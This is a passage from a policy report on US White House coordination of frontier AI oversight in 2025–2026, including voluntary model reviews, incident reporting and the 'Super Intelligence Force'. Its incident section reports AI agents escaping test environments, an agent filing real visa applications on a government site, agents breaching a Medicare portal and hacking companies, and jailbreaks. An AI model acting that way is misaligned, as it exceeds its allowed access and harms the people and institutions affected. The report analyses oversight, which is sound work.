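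Biden had already raised the head of OSTP to cabinet rank, and he never created the council. It would have made Vice President Harris chair of two councils at once.

### Biden's AI Council

Biden set up the White House AI Council in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which covered the safety and use of AI. The council had more than two dozen members, mostly heads of departments and White House offices. Biden chose Bruce Reed, a close aide and his deputy chief of staff for policy, as chair rather than the vice president or a department head. The order did not provide for a separate staff.

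The council's main job was to see that agencies carried out the rest of the order, which gave them well over a hundred tasks with deadlines. A year later, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due by then on time, more than a hundred of them. That was the administration's own count, and many of the tasks were reports or guidelines. Still, the council had a better record on deadlines than the space bodies, and having a close aide as chair may have helped.

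In the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The threshold for reporting was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. Commerce proposed a rule for regular quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it.

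Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, and the council ended with it. Unlike the Space Council in 1993, it had no statute to keep it legally in existence. Some of its work continued anyway. The Commerce Department had created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, which signed agreements with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic the following year to test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new emphasis on national security and competition, but the testers and their links to the companies remained.

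### David Sacks as AI adviser

Trump replaced the council with one person. In December 2024 he chose David Sacks, a technology investor, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post the press called "AI czar". Sacks was a special government employee, which let him keep his job in venture capital but limited him to 130 days of government work a year. He had no department, relied on other offices for staff, and depended on Trump's attention.

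The arrangement produced a policy quickly. In January 2025 Trump gave Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for AI, and the White House published it that July, almost exactly on schedule. The plan favoured building data centres faster and having fewer rules. The administration broadly agreed on these aims, so it could settle them without a council.

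Sacks had less success where Congress had to act. He supported a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law, however, and California's law on frontier AI has stayed in force.

In March 2026 Sacks gave up the adviser's post, having used up his allotted days. He and Kratsios remained co-chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts and executives. By then the administration was shifting its attention from speeding up AI to dealing with what the newest models could do.

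### The June order and the reviews before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security that lets developers submit frontier models to the government for testing before release. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, and the Commerce Department's AI centre do the testing, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by Emergent, a software company that also publishes AI news. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the Commerce Department manages the reviews. Curi also reports that unnamed sources said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all used the reviews for their top models.

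The order lets agencies offer to review a model, but the company must agree. A developer can decline, or release a model that worries the testers, without breaking the law. In this respect the order is weaker than Biden's 2023 reporting duty, which was mandatory for every developer above the threshold. But a review also goes further than the 2023 duty, because it lets the government's experts examine the model themselves, while the duty gave officials the companies' own test results.

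Voluntary participation has worked reasonably well so far, since three of the leading American developers have taken part. These companies sell to the government and want its goodwill. They also benefit if officials find a dangerous flaw before the public does. Voluntary participation is much less useful with a company that wants to release a model quickly and expects a bad result, because such a company has the most reason to stay away.

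In July the administration added a second voluntary scheme. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that a coordination group would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. A model that can find software flaws could help an electric utility repair its systems or help a hacker attack them, so the utility needs to hear about the flaws first.

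### Two events on 29 September

Trump created the task force soon after a White House event on 29 September 2026, where he signed an executive order and AI executives signed an accord. Neither document set up the task force, though press accounts sometimes conflate its creation with the event.

The White House's order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, as the White House explained in a fact sheet that day. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, adds that agencies are not to acknowledge the older term at all, and that Kratsios had 60 days to make a submission to Congress. The office Congress created in 2021 keeps its old name because it is set in statute. Commerce's testing centre is easier to rename, and Emergent now calls it the Center for Advancing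 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The accord is a one-page pledge on safety. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined, according to Stan. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the signatories promised four layers of controls and audits. The document has no penalties or timeline. Trump has called it "morally binding", conceding that it isn't legally binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

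### How Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. He wrote that it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

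Stan described the new body as having "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government". That is a fair account of its formal position, but officials who work for the president can meet without statutory authority. The body's practical authority comes from Trump and from the jobs its members already have.

| Official | Regular job | Part in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; leads work on the accord |
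| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair; consults industry |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Vice chair; designs incident reporting |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | One of the four leaders |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Secretary of the treasury | Member |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Leads the accord work with Clayton |

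*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios also attended the November meeting, according to Emergent. Lutnick's presence matters because his department manages the model reviews.

Clayton is an unusual choice to lead domestic technology policy. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and took over the intelligence post in the summer of 2026. Curi reports that people expect him to bring cohesion to the group, as he does with the intelligence agencies. The comparison is imperfect because Congress gave the intelligence director some control over those agencies' budgets but none over Commerce's. If Lutnick and Michael disagree about who should test a model, Clayton has to persuade them or take the dispute to Trump or Wiles.

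Kupor's regular job is managing federal personnel policy. He previously worked in Silicon Valley and knows the companies, but like Clayton he has a large organisation to run. None of the four leaders works on AI policy full time. Ferguson's agency, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. A company may hesitate to tell the coordinators about an escape when one of them could use the information against it.

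The original line-up left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA works more closely than any other part of the government with power companies, hospitals and others on computer security. Cairncross can cover some of the policy, but his office lacks CISA's technical staff and its contacts with those organizations.

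### From the first warning to the November meeting

The task force acted before it had formally met. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing found and submitted a real visa form on a State Department website when the practice copy it was supposed to fill in failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the episode prompted the task force's first "action". Its leaders told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

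Anthropic had reported the episode itself, so it was an odd basis for a warning about silence. Other companies had given better reasons for such a warning. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. After Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google said nothing in public for nearly two months, until The Wall Street Journal asked. Fischer and Presta, who describe both cases, note that no federal law clearly required either company to report. The task force had no legal power to enforce its demand.

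The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability".

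The choice of authors weakens the report before it is written. Sacks co-chairs the advisory council, and the members Trump named in March 2026 include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. They know the technology well, but Meta and Google would be subject to any rules on model control that the report supported. The Space Council's Users' Advisory Group had the same conflict of interest.

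At the same meeting, Michael took on designing a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a Bloomberg report that the members discussed no new laws or rules. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during the training of advanced models. The agencies must have started on this guidance before the meeting. CISA's participation suggests that it still had a role in the technical work despite its absence from the leadership.

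The members met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for incident reporting, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The group also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to reveal attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

Emergent reports that the task force recommended that agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months if they report critical incidents, because the existing approach discouraged them from sharing information. Emergent dates the meeting two days late, so its details need some caution. But on 23 November Newsroom America carried a notice of a bulletin by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which confirms that the task force made recommendations on liability for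 cyberattacks.

This was a sharp change from October's threats, and a sensible one if the aim is to learn about incidents, because a company that expects a penalty will consult its lawyers before it calls the government. But a company could report a serious failure it caused mainly to escape the consequences, so the protection should cover the act of reporting and not the carelessness behind the incident. The protection is only a recommendation, and each agency has to decide whether to follow it.

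By early December, the task force had issued a warning, adopted a charter, ordered a report and made recommendations on liability. This is a fair amount for two months, though none of it compels a company or an agency to do anything. The task force had not yet finished the reporting standards or delivered its final recommendations to Trump.

### The dispute over oversight and speed

The task force has to settle a disagreement about oversight among the people closest to it. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow model development and of rules that might reduce competition among frontier companies.

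The wary side has two main arguments. The first is that a review lasting months could erase much of an American developer's lead over Chinese rivals. Kupor said that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win", and that Trump had ordered that there be no bottleneck to innovation. The second is that large companies may ask for regulation partly to keep out new competitors, which can less easily afford auditors and lawyers. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, when he said it was pursuing "regulatory capture" by frightening people.

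Kupor also told Curi that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it, because the technology would overtake the rules and they would have unintended effects. This argument is persuasive for detailed technical standards but much less so for a duty to report incidents, since a government can require reports of hacks within three days without knowing how next year's models will work.

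Curi does not give Bessent's and Wiles's reasons, but their jobs suggest some. The Treasury is responsible for keeping the financial system stable, and banks are among the obvious targets of an AI-powered attack. Wiles has to think about voters, who are increasingly anxious about AI. The summer's incidents strengthened their case, because the public learned what had happened in some of them only when independent researchers found out. Oversight also helps protect the companies' lead by reducing the risk of a disaster, which could bring much harsher rules than either side wants.

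As a compromise, the administration lets companies police themselves under the threat of legal liability. Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits, reported directly to a company's board, carry consequences under securities law comparable to those of ordinary regulation. Shareholders could sue a board that ignores an auditor's warning. This gives directors a reason to pay attention, but mainly to risks that would hurt investors, and the threat is weaker at companies that don't sell shares to the public.

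Other kinds of liability are uncertain too. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays when a model causes damage. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) cites experts who warn that American law may not cover agents that act by themselves. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally entered a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta explain that if an agent broke in on its own, prosecutors may find nobody with the necessary intent. A policy that relies on liability instead of rules needs working liability law, which only Congress, the states or the courts can supply.

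For now, the sceptics of regulation hold the better positions. Michael is designing the reporting system, and Sacks helps lead the panel that will write the report on risk. Wiles has the advantage at the end of the process, because the task force reports to both her and Trump. Kupor suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies. That would fit the government's existing structure, but the agencies would still need a coordinator after February.

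### What rests on law, on orders and on consent

The table separates the current arrangements by what holds them up. Most of them depend on the president, the companies or both.

| Arrangement | What it rests on | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Office | Act of Congress | Congress; otherwise the initiative expires in January 2031 |
| Reviews of models before release | June 2026 order and company consent | The president, or each company for its own models |
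| "Super intelligence" as the official term | Order of 29 September 2026 | The president |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's announcement and a charter | The president; its 120 days end on 12 February 2027 |
| Safety accord | Company consent | Any signatory, for itself |
| Reports of AI incidents | State law for the most serious ones, otherwise consent | States or companies |
| Sharing of information on cyber threats | Federal law of 2015 | Congress, by letting it expire |

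State law is the main source of compulsory reporting, but it covers little so far. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define a critical incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition. Even under the strictest of these laws, disclosing the Medicare breach and the visa applications would probably have remained voluntary.

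Congress has not written the model reviews, the accord or the task force into law, and at the end of November 2026 no federal law clearly required companies to report an escaped agent. Stanciuc reported in October that members were drafting bills, and The Express Tribune reported in November that Democrats planned many more for when they take control of Congress. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about six weeks before the task force's time runs out, so any recommendation that needs a statute will go to legislators who had no part in setting up the task force.

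The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire sooner, in December 2026. It protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find, activities that could otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. The task force has asked infrastructure companies to be more open about attacks, but it cannot extend the legal protection that many of them rely on when they share this information.

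## Where space and frontier AI are alike and where they differ

The case for applying the space councils' lessons to AI assumes that frontier AI resembles space in four ways: several agencies share authority over the field, civil and security uses overlap, rivalry with another power gets the president's attention, and only the White House can settle disputes between departments. If all four hold, AI should need a coordinator for the same reasons space did, and that coordinator should face similar problems.

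### Testing the premises

Authority over AI is at least as divided as authority over space. Trump's June 2026 order behind the model reviews, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through CISA) to design the testing framework. It required only that Commerce be consulted, and a May draft had left Commerce out of the consultations, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Yet Commerce now manages the reviews. State laws on frontier models divide authority further, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out. The space councils had no comparable problem, because states do not license satellites.

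Civil and security uses overlap even more in AI than in space. Congress could divide space work between NASA and the Pentagon in 1958 because a spacecraft's purpose is decided before launch. The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot settle its purpose in advance, because users decide what to do with it after release. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities, which can help both defenders and attackers. Dividing AI work by purpose, as Congress did for space, would therefore place the same model under both civil and security agencies.

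Rivalry draws presidents' attention to both fields, but it has pushed policy in different directions. In 1961 beating the Soviet Union required the government to do more, whereas in 2026 many officials think that beating China requires it to do less. Trump pulled the May draft hours before he was due to sign it because of concerns that it could slow American firms, according to Just Security, an online law journal. The version he signed cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Unlike Johnson with the Moon programme, an AI coordinator therefore cannot count on rivalry to build support for oversight.

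The fourth premise is only partly true of AI. The president can still overrule any department, but many of the hardest disputes are between the government and a company, and courts can decide those. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, and the two have been fighting over it in federal court. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a 2026 Just Security article by a law professor, argues that courts would also quickly block a compulsory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute. The space councils rarely faced this risk because they mostly divided up the government's own work.

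The premises therefore support having a White House coordinator for AI, but give less reason to expect that it could achieve what the best space councils did.

### Private companies build the models

The government paid for the early space programme and decided what to build. Once Kennedy, Congress and NASA agreed on a Moon landing, work could begin. Agreement within the government achieves much less in AI, because companies choose which models to train and when to release them. AI policy can therefore rely less on the main lesson of 1961, that a coordinator with the president's support can turn a recommendation into a national programme within weeks.

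Federal budgets have much less influence on frontier AI than on space technology. Congress stopped the Space Exploration Initiative by refusing to fund it, but withholding funds cannot stop a company from training a model with private money. Budgets still matter for oversight, because underfunding can leave the government without enough skilled people to test the model.

### The government has to judge their products

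Space councils mostly set goals and divided tasks, so a compromise between departments was often good enough. Whether a model is safe to release is partly a question of fact, which departments cannot settle by compromise. According to Just Security, scientists can test a drug with a known formula, but a frontier model has billions of numerical parameters. In 1962 Kennedy could leave the choice of a route to the Moon to NASA's engineers, but much of the expertise on a frontier model belongs to the company that wants to release it.

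A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard such judgments can be. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Anthropic said the government was worried about jailbreaks, but the company considered these flaws minor and common to other models. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

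The order also led some observers to wonder whether officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. The example is hypothetical and the centre is a think tank critical of Trump, but the concern is reasonable when the standards are secret. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the centre's article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

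The finding that a chair needs access to the president is harder to apply to AI. Quayle's access helped him replace the head of NASA, who already worked for President Bush. An AI coordinator also needs the president's support to get departments to act, but companies may doubt the coordinator's fairness if the president seems to be deciding individual cases. The space councils offer little guidance on combining that support with independence, because they seldom had to judge one company's product.

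### AI models change faster than space policy

Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. That was 75 days after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* by the Chinese technology site TMTPost. OpenAI had previewed an earlier model, GPT-5.6, 69 days before GPT-6 Astra. The table uses 75-day intervals to measure how long several policies took.

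| Policy | Time taken | 75-day intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite-tracking directive, 2018 | Under 4 months from Pence's request | About 1.5 |
| Proposal to certify new space activities, 2026 | 223 days from Trump's order | 3 |
| Space transportation policy, 2026 | 245 days from Trump's order | 3.3 |
| National space policy, 2010 | 17 months from Obama's inauguration | About 7 |
| National space policy, 2006 | At least 3 years of writing | About 15 |
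| AI testing framework, 2026 | About 2 months from Trump's order | Just under 1 |
| Super Intelligence Force's work, 2026–27 | 120 days allotted | 1.6 |

These figures are a rough guide because they have different starting points and the release dates come from one company. A new release also does not always require a new policy. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra partly as a cheaper way to do professional work, whereas Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April led to the June order because the model was so good at hacking.

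Still, three years of weekly meetings, as under George W. Bush, would be far too slow for AI. How long a policy lasts is also a less clear sign of success for AI than for space. The 2013 space transportation policy lasted almost thirteen years, but a test designed for today's AI models could be useless within a year, even if a duty to report incidents would last longer.

The government has already moved faster on AI than it usually did on space. It finished the testing framework roughly on the 60-day schedule in the June order, so policymaking does not have to be slow. But speed has drawbacks, and in this case the public could not see the result.

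Release intervals also help explain the argument over reviews. The 90 days of access in the May draft was longer than the gap between OpenAI's last two flagship models. Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to BGR. A long review would delay each model, which matters to a company whose competitors are only weeks behind. It would not necessarily reduce the number of releases, since a company can work on its next model while officials test the current one.

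### AI policy has faster and riskier levers

Space councils worked mainly through appropriations and presidential orders to agencies. Both took time, and agencies could resist. The policy tools for AI act on companies, and some work much faster.

The government's mildest tool is access for testing, which depends on a company's consent. The June order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, Commerce used export controls on Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company shut off both models, Mythos and Fable, for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable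 models*.

The legal basis for the order was probably a 2018 law that lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Commerce had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July officials had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". The term fairly describes the pressure on companies, which had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor, but it overstates the law, since OpenAI could have refused.

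Procurement, the government's power to choose what it buys, is a third lever, and it works best on companies that want federal contracts. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate with American testers. Officials were negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately. The framework also places no restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, after their release. Export controls would also do little by then, because copies could already be abroad.

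Only Congress can provide the fourth lever, a law that requires testing or lets officials halt a release under stated conditions. Members have introduced bills such as the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. A separate bipartisan draft from the spring would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury.

The space councils' usual problem was that agencies did too little. In AI, by contrast, a single department took two leading models offline within hours in June, soon after the president had ruled out compulsory licensing. It is not publicly known whether other departments agreed beforehand. An AI coordinator may therefore have to restrain departments as well as push them, and the space councils offer few examples of restraint.

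### Commercial space regulation is a closer parallel than Apollo

In commercial space, as in AI, companies build the product and several agencies each regulate a part of it. This can leave gaps, as with Earendil-1, a recent satellite that uses a mirror to reflect sunlight towards the Earth. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates satellites' radio signals, licensed it but said that concerns about reflecting sunlight were outside its jurisdiction, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026). Similarly, the Commerce Department can restrict exports of an AI model and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about it, but no federal law clearly requires either agency to decide whether the model is safe to release.

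The government has also responded to the two gaps in similar ways. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) proposes offering companies a voluntary certification for new kinds of missions. Other agencies could accept it in place of parts of their own reviews. Commerce would decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, and approve the mission unless it found a specific problem. Disputes would go from staff to deputies to cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The aim is to stop an unresolved disagreement from becoming "a de facto denial".

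This process addresses a problem that AI reviews could also face, but presuming approval would be harder to justify for AI. Satellite servicing has known hazards, and companies have spent years developing standards for it. Officials may not know what a new model can do until they test it, so approving it by default after a deadline could reward a company for being hard to evaluate.

Commercial space also shows how long a regulatory gap can last. According to Pillsbury, an OSTP report had already asked Congress to create a framework for new activities when the Space Council published its own plan in 2023. Commerce released its proposal in 2026, about ten weeks after the five-month deadline reported in ISS Tracker's *Office of Space Commerce releases mission authorization proposal* (2026). In September Commerce was still inviting companies to express interest. Commerce acknowledges in the proposal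 that three agencies were still conducting overlapping reviews on different timelines, despite Trump's 2018 directive to simplify licensing. The 2020 licensing rules did not fix the division of authority.

Voluntary schemes also have legal limits. The office's director told Congress in July that the office might need powers it lacked to fill the gaps completely. A legal analysis on Mondaq warns that the certification appears to bypass the normal process for making federal rules, and that other industries could copy it. The AI testing framework already has a similar weakness, because it lets officials act quickly but gives companies and the public fewer chances to challenge the terms.

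The strongest objection to this parallel is that commercial space has mandatory licensing and supervision, which AI lacks. Even a company with a new kind of spacecraft needs a launch licence, and usually a radio licence, before it can operate. The government also has a treaty duty to supervise private missions. An AI company can release a model without a federal licence, and no treaty requires the government to supervise it.

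This objection limits the parallel with commercial space, but Apollo offers even fewer lessons about regulating a private product because the government controlled that programme directly. Commercial space is a good guide to what happens when several agencies share responsibility for new technology, but not to how much power those agencies will have over a company that refuses to cooperate.

### Which lessons transfer

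| Lesson from space | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Departments need someone to prepare and settle their disputes | Yes | Authority over AI is at least as divided |
| A statute does not make a president use a coordinator | Yes | This depends on the president's choices, not the technology |
| Companies that advise the government have a stake in its policies | Yes | AI developers help design the framework for testing their own models |
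| Departments cannot close every legal gap by agreement | Yes | Compulsory AI testing would need a basis in statute |
| The president's support makes a chair effective | In part | It can move departments but make judgments about companies look biased |
| Policies need money as well as a signature | In part | Congress pays for the government's testers, but companies pay for the models |
| A larger expert staff can handle more policies | In part | AI staff also need the skill to check developers' claims |
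| Good policies should outlast the body that wrote them | In part | Reporting duties can last, but technical tests need frequent revision |
| Rivalry builds support for government action | In part | Fear of losing to China can also weaken oversight |
| Agencies can divide work into civil and military missions | No | The same AI model serves both purposes |
| The president can set a national goal and have agencies build it | No | Private companies choose and build frontier models |

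## Designs for AI coordination that outlasts a president

The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, almost two years before President Trump leaves office. He could extend the task force, replace it or return its work to the agencies, and his successor will face a similar choice in January 2029. Most realistic options are versions of four designs: a council chaired by the vice president, a process run by the National Security Council staff, a temporary task force led by one agency head, and an office created by law with a Senate-confirmed director.

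### The four designs

The table's last column assumes that Congress would model the new office on that of the national cyber director, who reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets and reports to Congress every year.

| | Vice president's council | National Security Council process | Temporary task force | Office founded in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order, with or without a law behind it | 1947 law, plus each president's own rules for its committees | Presidential order or announcement | Act of Congress |
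| Staff | A few of its own, others on loan | At most 200 professionals for all subjects, many of them on loan | The members' own aides | Career staff with their own budget |
| Influence on agency budgets | Informal | Informal, through the budget office | Direct only in the leader's own agency | Formal review of requests, if Congress provides for it |
| Access to secrets | Full for the vice president; staff need clearances | Full | Depends on the leader; very good under the intelligence director | Needs a guarantee in the law |
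| Duty to report to Congress | None, unless a law adds one | None on individual cases; the adviser rarely testifies | None as a group; the leader testifies about the agency | Yearly reports and testimony |
| Likely fate under a new president | Depends on the new vice president | The staff continue, but AI may lose priority | Closes | Continues in law, but may stand empty |

None of these bodies could spend an agency's money. The drug policy office that Congress created in 1988 has the strongest budget power Congress has given a White House coordinator. Its director can refuse to certify that an agency's drug control budget is adequate. An AI office with that power could object publicly if Commerce requested too little money for testing. A task force is in the weakest position, because Congress's yearly spending laws generally bar agencies from pooling funds for a joint body without specific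 approval.

A Senate-confirmed director can also be the president's personal adviser, so confirmation need not distance the director from the president. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that OSTP director, a Senate-confirmed post, and presidential science adviser were legally separate jobs, but that one person had always held both. Combining the jobs lets Congress question an adviser the president chose, though the adviser can still refuse to reveal their conversations with the president.

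### A model that can break into government networks

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer gives the government a new model 30 days before its planned release, the longest period the June 2026 order allows. On the tenth day, testers find that the model can break into a copy of a government network through an unreported flaw in software that banks also use.

Four parts of the government want different things. Commerce wants the company to add safeguards and release the model on schedule. The intelligence agencies want to keep the flaw secret until they know whether foreign hackers are using it. The Pentagon wants to repair its own systems first and use the model to find more flaws. The Treasury wants to warn the banks at once and delay the release until the banks have repaired their systems.

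They have twenty days to agree. Unless Congress has passed a new law by then, the company can release the model on day 30 whatever they decide, so a deadlock has the same effect as approval. The government could ask for a delay or threaten to stop buying from the company. The president could also have Commerce impose export controls, as it did on Anthropic in June 2026. The government has the same options under the first three designs, which differ mainly in who prepares the decision and how fast.

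With a council, the vice president's staff would collect the four positions in writing and look for a compromise, such as a private warning to banks and a two-week delay. A vice president with enough time and the president's support could probably settle the dispute within a week. But the staff would be too small to repeat the test, so they would have to rely on summaries from Commerce and the National Security Agency. Commerce is a party to the dispute, and the National Security Agency belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. If the Pentagon rejected the compromise, the vice president would have to take the matter to the president.

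The National Security Council staff would have an advantage because they already run a process for deciding whether to tell software makers about flaws that agencies find. The White House published the rules for that process in 2017. In an emergency, the national security adviser can skip the lower committees and get a decision from the president within a day. The staff could also compare the test results with secret reports on what foreign hackers know.

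The civilian side could lose out in this process. Trump sent the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, to fifteen officials, including the treasury secretary and the director of national intelligence but not the commerce secretary, whose department manages the model reviews. The memorandum directs the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The company in the hypothetical case might therefore get one request from Commerce and another from an intelligence official before the White House had settled on either.

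A task force like the present one would still exist in March 2027 only if Trump had extended it. The intelligence director, as its chair, would also have to judge a dispute between his own agencies and the Treasury. He could hand the case to Trump and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who could decide it the same day. But the evidence would be weak, because none of the task force's four leaders runs the Commerce reviews, and the members have no joint technical staff to tell them whether the proposed safeguards work.

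How much an office created by law could do depends on the powers Congress gives it. If the director can only coordinate, the law could require the departments to submit written positions within, say, five days and a joint recommendation within ten. The director would then have to explain the outcome to Congress, but the company could still go ahead.

A draft bill that Anthropic has been offering to lawmakers shows how a power to block AI releases could work. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which draws on a copy Politico obtained, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell Commerce. Commerce would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington,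 who would decide whether to stop the release. No other department could suspend the model.

Under the bill, the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Treasury would have to work through Commerce. That would prevent contradictory orders, but Commerce wants the release to go ahead and might not bring the case. A White House coordinator would help get the four to agree on whether to sue, and would help persuade the intelligence agencies to let the judge see secret evidence.

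Commerce might also lose. The government could block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control. A model that can break into one government network does not automatically meet that test. Commerce would have to show what an attacker could do next, perhaps by proving that the same flaw would let the model break into banks.

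The National Security Council's process would probably be the fastest of these and have the best intelligence. The court route is slower, but it would let the company answer the evidence and give the government an order that the company must obey. A judge might need more than the twenty days available, so a law of this kind should allow a short hold while the court considers the case.

### A new president in January 2029

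The second test is what would be left of each body after the inauguration on 20 January 2029. The table assumes that each body is still active the day before and that the new president does not want it.

| Design | Staff | Test records | Agreements with companies | Duties on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president's council | Leave, or return to their agencies | Its own copies go to the National Archives | Only those that an agency signed | None |
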